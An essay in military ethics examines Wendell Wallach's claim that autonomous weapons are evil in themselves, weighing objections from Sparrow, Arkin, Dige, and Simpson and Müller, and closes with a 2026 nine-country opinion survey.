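# Wendell Wallach's argument that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves

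## The proposal and the idea of a weapon evil in itself

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology at Yale University, has argued since 2012 that machines must not choose and attack human targets on their own. Many critics of such weapons worry that they will malfunction or make wars easier to start. Wallach goes further and holds that this way of killing is *malum in se*, Latin for "evil in itself", like rape and biological warfare. He also argues that the laws of war already prohibit such attacks, and that a US president could declare this by executive order, a written directive to the executive branch, without waiting for a new treaty.

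An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it in nearly the same words in *Autonomous weapons* (2016). Remotely piloted drones do not qualify, because a human operator decides when they fire. Land mines are harder to classify, since a pressure plate also "selects" whoever steps on it. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) therefore adds that the weapon must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom or what it will attack and why. This condition excludes mines and automatic guns such as the Phalanx, which defends ships at close range.

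### How the proposal developed

Wallach had the idea for the proposal on 18 February 2012. According to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race*, he was changing planes at Reagan Airport on his way back from a conference on directed-energy weapons when he realized that the White House was a good place to start. He drafted a proposal for an executive order and circulated it, unpublished, among military and government officials. Several former generals came to support it.

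Wallach brought the thesis to a wider public in January 2013 with *Terminating the Terminator* (Wallach, 2013). Two months earlier, the campaigning group Human Rights Watch had called for an international ban on autonomous weapons, and within days the US Defense Department had issued a directive on how it would develop and use them. *Terminating the Terminator* responded to both. Wallach wrote that machines that pick targets and start using force are "not just a bad idea, but also mala in se", because machines lack discrimination, empathy and a sense of proportion, and because nobody can hold a machine responsible.

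Wallach repeated the argument in his 2015 book *A Dangerous Master*. The Center for Law Science & Innovation's *Worldwide Web Watch* quotes passages from an excerpt that use the 2013 wording on responsibility. In February 2016 Wallach took the proposal to the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). His abstract, AAAS's *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, lists the presidential order among three policy recommendations. The Fiscal Times' report on the talk, *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (2016), gives somewhat different reasons why autonomous weapons are evil in themselves: they are unpredictable, nobody can fully control them, and their use would make it hard to fix responsibility for a wrongful death. This is a journalist's paraphrase, so the difference may not be Wallach's own.

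Two months later, on 12 April 2016, Wallach testified in Geneva to the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. His testimony did not include the words *mala in se*. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) argued almost entirely from risk, saying that complex systems sometimes behave in ways nobody foresaw, that exhaustive testing is impossible, and that the danger grows with the power of a system's munitions.

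A year later, Wallach (2017) again called autonomous weapons evil in themselves, but limited the claim. His article *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, repeated the 2013 reasons word for word but applied them to autonomous weapons "used for offensive purposes". He also accepted exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming missiles and probably for future weapons that protect refugees. The missile exception is consistent with his thesis, since no person is the target. The refugee exception is harder to reconcile with it, because the ban on rape, which is also considered evil in itself, has no exception for cases where it might protect refugees.

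### The rules an attack must satisfy

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war. Philosophers in the just war tradition, who ask when and how a war can be fought justly, treat much the same rules as moral principles. Two of these rules come up throughout the dispute.

Distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, requires more than recognising a weapon. As Sparrow points out, men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour without belonging to any fighting force, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A combatant also stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

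Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. No fixed ratio determines what is excessive, because that depends on what the attack would achieve, what other means are available and what would happen if the commander waited. Human Rights Watch (2016) describes proportionality as a case-by-case judgement, which lawyers traditionally measure against what a reasonable commander would have decided.

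### Evil in itself and evil because forbidden

Criminal lawyers have long distinguished acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them (*malum prohibitum*), such as driving on the left in France, from acts that would be wrong even without a law against them (*malum in se*), such as murder. Wallach credits the term *malum in se* to Roman philosophers, while Morten Dige (2012), in *Explaining the Principle of Mala in Se*, traces the concept to criminal law. Just war theorists borrowed the distinction, whatever its origin, to say that some ways of fighting are wrong whether or not any treaty mentions them.

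If a weapon is evil in itself, using it is morally wrong in any context, as C. Anthony Pfaff (2020) explains in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*. Pfaff, who teaches at the US Army War College, denies that autonomous weapons meet this standard, but he concedes that if they did, the United States' only proper course would be to work for an international ban. Wallach wants the label because it takes a weapon out of the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, and for the same reason he needs to justify applying it.

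What belongs in the class? Dige starts from a list by the philosopher Brian Orend, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*:

- mass rape campaigns
- genocide or ethnic cleansing
- poison, and treachery such as disguising soldiers as Red Cross workers
- forcing captured soldiers to fight against their own side
- weapons whose effects nobody can control, such as biological agents

Poison has the longest legal history of these. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid armies to use "poison or poisoned weapons", and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes doing so a war crime. Writers who compare autonomous weapons with poison draw on this wider tradition. In his own articles of 2013 and 2017, Wallach compares autonomous weapons with rape and biological weapons and never mentions poison.

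Poison can be very precise. An assassin who poisons one general's wine hits a military target and nobody else. Dige finds poison's place on the list "a bit odd" and guesses that older writers despised poisoning as cowardly. The rest of the list is mixed too, and Dige warns against expecting a single feature to explain the whole list.

### What could make a means evil in itself

A sceptic will say that "evil in itself" is always shorthand for breaking some more ordinary rule. Dige tests this claim by asking what the ordinary rules can explain.

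Some means of war harm the wrong people. Mass rape and ethnic cleansing typically target civilians directly, and land mines go on maiming civilians after the fighting stops. Other means, such as nuclear bombs and napalm, harm too many people. Dige calls this "horizontal" disproportion because it concerns how widely the harm spreads.

But neither explanation shows that the evil lies in the weapon itself rather than in how it is used. Cluster bombs could conceivably be used in a way that causes few casualties, and ordinary weapons can kill disproportionately. Dige's example is the American attack on Iraqi troops retreating at the end of the 1991 Gulf War, which people later called a "turkey shoot".

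The worst methods are usually militarily unnecessary, but that is the wrong kind of reason to reject them. Dige borrows a remark from the philosopher Bernard Williams about a man who, discussing business rivals, says that of course we could have them all killed, but we should set that aside from the start. An army that rejects mass rape after weighing the pros and cons is no more reassuring than this man, because it too treats the act as an option to consider.

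So Dige adds a "vertical" measure, the depth of harm to one person. By this measure, a means can be evil because it makes people suffer in a way that nobody should have to endure, whoever they are and however few. He cites doctors in Gaza who, during the Israeli operation that began in December 2008, described children with limbs torn off and the flesh seared shut. Dige attributes the injuries to a type of metal-powder bomb that Israel denied using. He also points to the CCW, the 1980 convention that restricts incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and munitions whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Wallach testified before the convention's members in 2016.

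The argument that being evil in itself cannot be reduced to breaking the usual rules of war rests on the example of an army that rapes only enemy combatants. The army respects distinction, since its victims are people it may lawfully shoot. Suppose it also keeps the numbers down and acts only where it sees a real military need. It then meets every ordinary rule, yet the rape is still an atrocity. Dige is inclined to say that it is as bad as the rape of civilians. A soldier's conduct can make him liable to attack, meaning that he loses the right not to be attacked, but no conduct can make anyone liable to rape.

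I think the example supports Dige's argument, with one complication. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that hostility should be aimed at the soldier and at what makes him a threat, not at the human being who happens to be a soldier. Orend reasons the same way about bullets filled with glass shards, which go on injuring a man long after he has ceased to be dangerous. On that view, combat rape is wrong because it is directed at the wrong target, which brings back the principle of distinction. Dige prefers to argue that such means degrade the victim and destroy the basis of a life worth living. But he does not claim to have a complete theory, and he keeps "no means *mala in se*" as a separate principle until someone has a better one.

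### Whether the prohibition is absolute

The philosopher Jeff McMahan poses the hardest challenge to Dige, arguing that a terrorist responsible for a ticking bomb has no remaining right against torture. Dige replies by imagining that officers have captured a would-be suicide bomber who can withstand ordinary torture but, having been raped in the past, would break if threatened with rape. If there is no limit to what a guilty person can be liable to suffer, raping her could be justified when the stakes are high enough. Dige takes that as a reason to reject the premise. A follower of McMahan could accept the conclusion in principle and still want the law to forbid the practice without exception, which is roughly McMahan's own position on torture.

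In his final section, Dige leaves open the general dispute over absolute prohibitions and turns to policy. Torture and mass rape need training, equipment and orders, and napalm has to be obtained beforehand. We might excuse a cornered man who throws acid at his attacker, but we would think differently of a man who carries a bucket of acid every day in case someone corners him. Governments are like the second man because they decide in advance which weapons to stock. Dige therefore argues that they should accept a higher *risk* of defeat and go without evil weapons. He adds that in the real world some other strategy is always available, but he offers little evidence for this hopeful claim.

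Dige's point about policy carries over easily to autonomous weapons, which take years of planning to build. He also says that torturers are "guided by evil" because their purpose is to cause unbearable pain, and they would improve the method if the pain were bearable. This point does not carry over, since the engineers of an autonomous weapon need not have such a purpose.

### Sparrow's objections to the category

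In *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, Sparrow (2016) raises two objections to deriving the category of weapons evil in themselves from distinction and proportionality. One is that a weapon's effects depend on where people use it. Anti-personnel mines are notorious for killing civilians, yet an army can lay them around a fixed installation, mark the ground and fence it off. Dige makes the same concession about the minefield between North and South Korea. If even land mines can be used discriminately, very few weapons are indiscriminate by nature.

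The other objection is that the derivation makes the category "evil in itself" redundant. If a weapon is evil only because it breaks the rule of distinction, calling it evil in itself adds emphasis but no further reason to condemn it.

Sparrow finds the appeal to suffering more persuasive, but he doubts that it holds up once we consider the suffering caused by weapons everyone accepts. Lawful shells and bombs leave soldiers burned or bleeding to death in the mud. This objection weakens Dige's examples of exotic munitions much more than the example of combat rape, because the wrong of rape doesn't consist in the amount of pain it causes.

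Sparrow still keeps the category of weapons evil in themselves, but he softens it. He argues that only the most hardline moralist would refuse to use a forbidden weapon however many lives were at stake, so it may be better to say that using one is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives. He also admits that people have always disputed which weapons belong in the category, and that chemical weapons were once thought a legitimate means of war. His own case against autonomous weapons appeals to respect for the enemy's humanity.

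Wallach's thesis needs an account of what makes autonomous weapons evil. If they are evil because they hit the wrong people or too many people, both of Sparrow's objections apply, and the evil might disappear if the machine were more accurate or were used over an empty stretch of ocean. If the evil lies in what happens to the victim, the difficulty is that a missile makes the same wound whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. Wallach would then have to show either that nobody can be liable to death by a machine's decision, just as nobody can be liable to rape, or that the evil lies in something Dige did not consider, such as the absence of anyone who can answer for the killing.

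## Wallach's reasons and the objections to them

Wallach gave two reasons in 2013 for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves, and his later writing supplies a third. Written out as an argument, they run:

1. Machines "lack discrimination, empathy, and the capacity to make the proportional judgments" that war requires (the capacity premise).
2. Machines "cannot be held responsible for their actions" (the responsibility premise).
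3. Autonomous weapons sometimes act in ways that nobody foresaw, so nobody fully controls them (the unpredictability premise).
4. It is evil in itself to kill people by a means with these defects.
5. Therefore it is evil in itself to kill people with autonomous weapons.

In 2016 and 2017, Wallach himself used the unpredictability of autonomous weapons to support a more modest claim, that states should ban at least some of them. Only the journalist's account of his 2016 talk connects unpredictability to intrinsic evil.

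Wallach does not state step 4, but his argument needs it. Taken literally, the step is false, because a rifle bullet also lacks empathy and cannot stand trial. These defects can matter only in something that decides whom to kill. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* offers a principle that would repair the step: "Only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans." But this principle nearly restates the conclusion, so Wallach still has to show from the three premises why it is true.

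If autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, better sensors and software should not make them acceptable, just as better training for torturers does not make torture acceptable.

### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Human soldiers are the natural comparison, and their record is poor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not say that they would.

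Arkin thinks robots could do better than human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It could carry better sensors than a soldier and combine information from many sources faster. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only what fits their expectations. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

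Arkin documents human failings much better than machine abilities. The survey covered attitudes and rough treatment, and it provides little evidence of how often soldiers shoot the wrong person by mistake. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. He expects robots to outdo soldiers in narrow settings eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards.

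Still, the survey raises a problem for Wallach's point about empathy. About 17% of respondents agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents. A Marine who believes this has little of the empathy that Wallach says machines lack. Yet if he shoots an armed enemy attacking his position, few people would call it evil in itself.

### Wallach's two replies

Wallach called the prospect of such robots "highly speculative". Systems with these abilities may never exist, he wrote, and war is no place to test them. He is not hostile to the idea of moral machines, and co-wrote a book, *Moral Machines*, about how to build them. His reply is sensible advice for a defence ministry, but it concedes too much to support the claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, because it rejects Arkin's robots only on the ground that nobody has built them yet. The Center for a New American Security,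 a Washington think tank, made this point at the Geneva meeting where Wallach testified. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) objects to any ban based on the current state of technology and asks, "What if technology improves?"

Wallach's other, cleverer reply is that if robots ever become ethical actors whom we can hold responsible, we can start debating whether they are still machines and whether they deserve some form of personhood. Anything that can answer for its actions then no longer counts as a machine. No advance in engineering can refute the responsibility premise, but only because the premise has become true by definition.

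The capacity premise lacks such protection. A weapon could become better than any soldier at recognising civilians while remaining incapable of guilt. Wallach would still have to call it a machine, even though it could discriminate between civilians and combatants.

Wallach could escape this objection only if good judgement in war required moral agency. Sparrow comes close to saying that it does. He doubts that a computer could judge proportionality without human-level general intelligence, and he argues that telling murder from lawful killing takes a grasp of intention, rights and justice. But he made that forecast in 2016, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. He also thinks that in some places a weapon would need much less judgement.

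### Settings with few civilians

Sparrow expects machines to struggle for the foreseeable future with insurgents or infantry in cities. But he denies that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, because the difficulty depends on what else is in the area. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets. Tanks and self-propelled guns usually differ from cars and lorries in shape and in heat and radar signature, and target-recognition systems could already tell them apart when he was writing. If commanders also confine the weapon to a "kill box", a marked-out area where every military object is worth destroying, they have made most of the proportionality judgement in advance. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, add space and nearly uninhabited land to the easier settings.

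Even at sea, a warship that is no longer a military threat, because it has lost its guns or needs every hand just to stay afloat, may look like a working one on radar or infrared. People can often infer the crew's situation from context. Sparrow considers "surrender beacons" that a ship could switch on, but these would not help a crew too badly wounded to use them.

Sparrow also disputes Arkin's standard. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other officers kill three. It is reasonable to expect people to obey the rule perfectly, even though they seldom do. An army that sends in a machine knowing that it will break the rule can defend itself only by comparing death tolls. This is a good reply to Arkin, but it does not help Wallach much, because it still judges machines by their performance, and a machine might obey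 the rule perfectly in some stretches of sea.

### Who answers for the killing

A machine's inability to bear blame does not seem to matter as long as some person bears it. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, the court tries the soldier, not the rifle. Arkin takes this view and says that a human must always bear responsibility in the end. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) likewise describes today's autonomous weapons as tools and calls the operator a better candidate for blame.

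Wallach put his point better in an interview for Gizmodo's *The Case Against Autonomous Killing Machines*. He said that international law requires a human to take direct responsibility for lethal force, and he doubted that a human supervisor could always react in time to stop a weapon. The problem in this version is that nobody may be responsible, a claim that needs its own argument.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised the problem that philosophers now discuss as the responsibility gap. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it.

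The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a system that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. He accepts that the commanding officer is responsible when a weapon is merely unreliable, just as we hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it unfair to blame the officer for a choice that the officer's orders did not determine. Punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, and then it would be a moral person, whose death in battle should trouble us as much as a soldier's. Wallach similarly suggests that a responsible robot may no longer be a machine.

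The responsibility gap, if it exists, arises only for advanced machines. Sparrow classed the autonomous weapons of 2007 with other long-range weapons that may go astray. By 2016 he had conceded that the argument was controversial and that some weapons then being designed would have no agency at all. This is a problem for Wallach because his premises about capacity and responsibility fit different weapons. A crude machine cannot discriminate, but its commander is plainly to blame for what it does. The machines that might leave nobody to blame are the sophisticated ones, which might also discriminate well.

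Simpson and Müller deny that there would be a gap even then. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army are responsible for the killings carried out by the children they abducted and armed. It is negligent to entrust a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it, just as it is to hand a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. The comparison with children therefore counts against Sparrow, because a half-competent agent, if anything, gives us more reason to blame whoever armed it.

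### What unpredictability adds

Wallach's work on unpredictability suggests an answer: we cannot fairly blame a commander for something nobody could have foreseen. He told the Geneva meeting about "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for disasters that happen in very complex systems even though nobody does anything wrong. The standard example is the near meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

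Wallach also cites the case of a Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft that landed safely in December 1999 but then ran off the runway. Its nose collapsed, and the damage came to $5.3 million. The operators had misunderstood what the system was trying to do. Wallach argues that giving the aircraft more autonomy would not necessarily have helped, because people find it harder to anticipate what a smarter system will do. Testing also has limits, because every corrected error or new feature can change how the software behaves, and a system that learns may change again after the tests are over.

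The premise that autonomous weapons are unpredictable is the only one that technical progress might strengthen. Wallach says that learning and greater autonomy can make a weapon more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he allows that engineers may find new ways to verify such systems mathematically, and he calls the prospects of these methods an empirical question. On his account, the wrong also grows with the size of the warhead. That makes it a matter of weighing harms against benefits, which the label "evil in itself" was supposed to rule out.

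Unpredictability doesn't clearly create a responsibility gap either, because an officer who releases a weapon knowing it is erratic accepts the risk. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a more careful point in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, that commanders feel less responsible as their systems become less predictable. He may well be right, and this is a good reason to insist on control, but an officer who feels less responsible can still be guilty.

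The harder case is an officer who had every reason to trust the weapon. According to *Warfare*, the argument for a responsibility gap is strongest here, because it can seem unfair to blame the person who switched the machine on for an act they didn't foresee. Simpson and Müller accept that a machine could then kill a civilian without anyone being to blame, but they deny that this rules the weapon out.

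Simpson and Müller use a bridge as their model. Engineers build it to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires, and then a once-in-300-years flood brings it down. People die, and nobody is at fault. The important question is whether it was fair to expose them to the risk. Simpson and Müller explore this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, adding a third policy to it. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths.

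| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; 1 million people: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; 10 million people: 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were. Policy G is also unequal, but everyone gains. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could resemble G. The attacking side's soldiers would face no danger, and the other side's civilians would be safer than if human soldiers had attacked. They require that the weapons put those civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

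They admit that nobody knows how easily machines will meet the first condition, but they don't need to know this to answer Wallach. If a death with nobody to blame were enough to make a technology evil in itself, bridges and nuclear power stations would be evil. Their argument assumes that enemy soldiers have no complaint about being killed, so it leaves open whether soldiers could object to being killed *by a machine*.

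### A walking bomb and a torpedo

Wallach's own test case is Big Dog, a robot made by Boston Dynamics. He imagines that an army loads it with explosives, gives it the GPS coordinates of a military outpost and programs it to explode on arrival. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians.

Big Dog fails on capacity, since it cannot tell a hospital from an outpost, but a camera and better software could fix this, as could the last-minute human inspection that Wallach wants. Responsibility is clear, because an officer picked the place and sent the robot there. If he could have checked the site again and didn't, he was negligent. The robot is also predictable, because it does exactly what its programmers told it to do and only the world around it has changed.

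Big Dog hardly "selects" a target, and Wallach calls it dumb. He recognizes that it resembles a cruise missile, which commanders can do little to redirect after launch. If sending Big Dog is evil in itself, then launching a cruise missile at a distant building probably is too, which is a much broader claim than Wallach set out to defend.

An autonomous torpedo could wait in a patch of ocean during a declared war, listen for the engines of enemy warships and attack the first one it hears. Arkin mentions loitering torpedoes among the weapons that already have limited autonomy. Unlike Big Dog, the torpedo selects its target, and it may kill a hundred sailors.

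Yet Wallach's premises apply less well to this torpedo. With no civilian ships nearby, it has little need to discriminate between targets and no civilian deaths to weigh. It might sink a crippled ship whose crew are no longer a threat, but a human submariner working from the same sounds could easily make the same mistake. It has no empathy, but neither does an ordinary torpedo. The officer who placed it wanted it to sink enemy warships, so he is responsible when it does. He can't predict which ship will come or when, but neither can an officer who lays a naval mine. The serious danger is an accident of the kind Wallach fears, such as sinking a neutral warship and starting a new conflict. That would be a disaster, but the risk of it does not make sinking an enemy ship evil in itself. Wallach's premises therefore don't show that anything is intrinsically wrong with how the sailors die.

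### Do the exceptions fit?

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach also considers exceptions besides missile defence and the protection of refugees. He says that states would have to debate whether to exempt combat zones without civilians, and that weapons which attack only unmanned submarines might qualify for an exemption. Exempting those weapons is no harder to reconcile with his thesis than exempting missile defence.

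The refugee exception conflicts with the capacity premise as well as with the claim of intrinsic evil. A weapon guarding a camp would have to tell attackers from refugees and aid workers in a crowd, the kind of setting where Sparrow expects machines to fail. Presumably the reason for the exception is that it might save lives.

Wallach is willing to discuss using autonomous weapons in zones without civilians. Soldiers there would still die by a machine's decision, and if that were evil in itself, there would be nothing to debate. His willingness to discuss it suggests that his argument depends largely on the danger to civilians.

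His restriction to "offensive purposes" is also hard to sustain. Gizmodo describes a sentry robot in the Korean demilitarised zone that could detect intruders but needed human permission to fire, and notes that a change of policy could remove that requirement. A sentry robot that fired on its own would be defensive, yet it would have no more empathy or accountability than an offensive one. Wallach partly recognises this, and says in a footnote that the defensive category should centre on weapons aimed at unmanned missiles. That would exclude the sentry, but also the weapon that guards the refugees.

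Wallach could reply that many evils have exceptions built into their definitions. Murder is evil in itself, for instance, but killing in self-defence isn't murder. This is fair, but we can explain why self-defence differs from murder, whereas Wallach's premises apply to the exempted weapons as much as to the forbidden ones. He even wants states that deploy an exempted weapon to ensure they can control it and to accept accountability for it. If they can do that for a weapon that protects refugees, it is hard to see why they could never do it for one that attacks.

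The remark about slavery is easier to defend. Wallach notes that the ancient Romans did not consider slavery evil, whereas all civilised people now do. He says that humanity's *perception* of evil can evolve, which is compatible with slavery having been evil all along, so today's tolerance of autonomous weapons would not prove that they are acceptable. But even a kind and competent slave owner wrongs the people he owns. For the comparison to hold, using an autonomous weapon would have to wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never hit a civilian and its commander answered for every shot, and Wallach has not explained how it would.

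## Whether killing by machine disrespects its victims

If an autonomous weapon hit only combatants, held its fire when they surrendered, and did both more reliably than any human soldier, objections about civilian deaths and faulty software would no longer apply. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, the philosophers Skerker, Purves and Jenkins describe the kind of objection that would remain, one that would count against the weapon even if using it won a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops.

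The responsibility gap seems to fail this test. If a machine never commits a war crime, it is hard to see why it matters that nobody could be blamed if it did.

Another idea is that soldiers must kill for the right reasons. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct, and a machine without beliefs or desires acts for no reasons, good or bad. But Skerker and colleagues point out that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, this concern would be an argument for replacing them with machines.

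### Nobody who decides

Sparrow looks instead at the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He starts from a principle in Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel wrote that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be directed at him "as a subject" and should express an attitude towards him, not merely towards the circumstances. The other person should also be able to recognise the attitude and see himself as its object.

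Nagel thought that even killing could satisfy this rule, because a soldier who fires at an enemy fighter is responding to something about that man, namely that he is fighting. An army that attacks the enemy by targeting the everyday life and survival of his countrymen is not responding to him in this way. Sparrow concludes that the principle of distinction is more than a rule for limiting deaths, because asking whether someone might have a right not to be attacked already treats him as a person.

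Sparrow writes that when an autonomous weapon chooses the target, there is in some fundamental sense "no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies, and that it seems profoundly disrespectful to kill a human being without any human intending to kill him.

Unlike Wallach's premises, this argument applies to a torpedo that waits in empty ocean and sinks an enemy warship without harming any civilians. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect* (2016), Sparrow mentions a real weapon of this kind, CAPTOR, an American naval mine with a tethered torpedo and sensors that could fire when it detected a submarine. If machines that choose whom to kill are wrong under Nagel's principle, CAPTOR may be wrong too, depending on whether it really chooses anything.

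### The commander behind the machine

Sparrow raises the main difficulty himself. He treats the robot as the killer, but today's robots are not moral agents, and we could equally call the robot a tool that an officer uses to kill people. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer and the victims.

An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon does not know who the victims will be, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away probably doesn't either. When a soldier buries a land mine, the victim's identity is not even settled, because the mine will kill whoever steps on it. If these weapons leave room for respect between killer and killed, it is not clear why an autonomous weapon would not.

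Sparrow replies that the comparison can also count against the older weapons, since many people are uneasy about land mines and anonymous long-range killing. He adds that people who praise autonomous weapons for making complex decisions without human input can't easily then call them mere tools. A machine might have enough agency, or something close enough to it, to break the link between the officer's intention and the victim's death.

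This second answer works only within a narrow range. A simple machine has no agency, so it just carries out the officer's intention. A machine that was a full moral agent could itself recognise its targets as persons and establish the relationship with them. Sparrow's strongest argument applies only to a machine between these two, with enough agency to interrupt the officer's intention but too little to form a proper one of its own. He concedes that at least some of the weapons then being designed had no agency. The difficulty may lessen as machines take over the planning as well as the shooting, since less of the killing would then follow from an officer's intention. Sparrow has since turned from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations in *Robots and Respect Revisited*.

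### Respect as a matter of convention

For weapons that are only tools, Sparrow grants that the officer has a relationship with the people the weapon kills, but falls back on the claim that this relationship is disrespectful.

Sparrow's best example is the treatment of the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet we regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom and can change over time, but the duty to respect the dead is deeper and much harder to revise. Sparrow thinks the same is true of killing by robot. We owe our enemies respect whatever anyone thinks, but shared social understandings partly determine which acts are disrespectful, and he believes most people now see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him "like vermin".

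Sparrow also uses this to answer the objection that a Hellfire missile makes the same wound whether a robot or a crewed helicopter fires it. If the robot is the officer's tool, he argues, then the robot is the weapon and the missile is only a part of it. The officer who sends an autonomous weapon is doing more than launching a Hellfire, so the means of killing can be wrong even though the wound is the same.

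Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is "(much) weaker" than critics of autonomous weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. He sees the campaign for a ban as an attempt to write a powerful and widespread intuition into international law. Opponents call the campaign premature because nobody has yet seen how the weapons perform. Sparrow replies that using them at all is disrespectful, so there is no need to wait for results.

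Wallach finds it unsettling to add a weapon by agreement to the *mala in se*, the class of things evil in themselves, but he answers that what belongs in that class has never been fixed. If the campaign succeeds, we will look back and say that it recognised something true all along. If it fails, he says in a note, the public may get used to robots that kill, as it got used to artillery and submarines, and then his argument "will eventually lapse".

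The two halves of this answer are hard to accept together. If killing by robot is disrespectful only while people see it that way, a successful campaign against it would have helped to sustain the wrong that campaigners claimed to discover. Driving on the left in France is wrong in a similar way. The duty not to endanger other people doesn't depend on any law, but the country's custom settles which side of the road is dangerous. Sparrow could fairly reply that his conventions are shared meanings, not formal rules, so the wrong exists before any treaty does. Even so, it differs from the wrong of rape, to which he compares it in the interview when he says that a good soldier does not rape captives and should likewise not send robots to kill. An army that saw nothing disrespectful in raping captives would still wrong them, but Sparrow's argument does not allow him to say the same about an army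 that had grown used to killing by robot.

### What people in nine countries think

Sparrow's argument therefore depends on what people believe. As evidence, he cited in 2016 an American opinion survey that had found high levels of hostility to robots that kill people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026.

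Respondents rated how far they agreed with three principles: that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. They also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4. The table gives average scores for two of the principles and for the autonomous defence system.

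| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
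| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

The answers about principle support Sparrow. In every country, including China, people strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. They also rated the autonomous defence system lowest of the six uses, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. People in Spain agreed with the principle almost as strongly as anyone, yet on average they rated the system, which appears to make such decisions without human control, as more appropriate than not.

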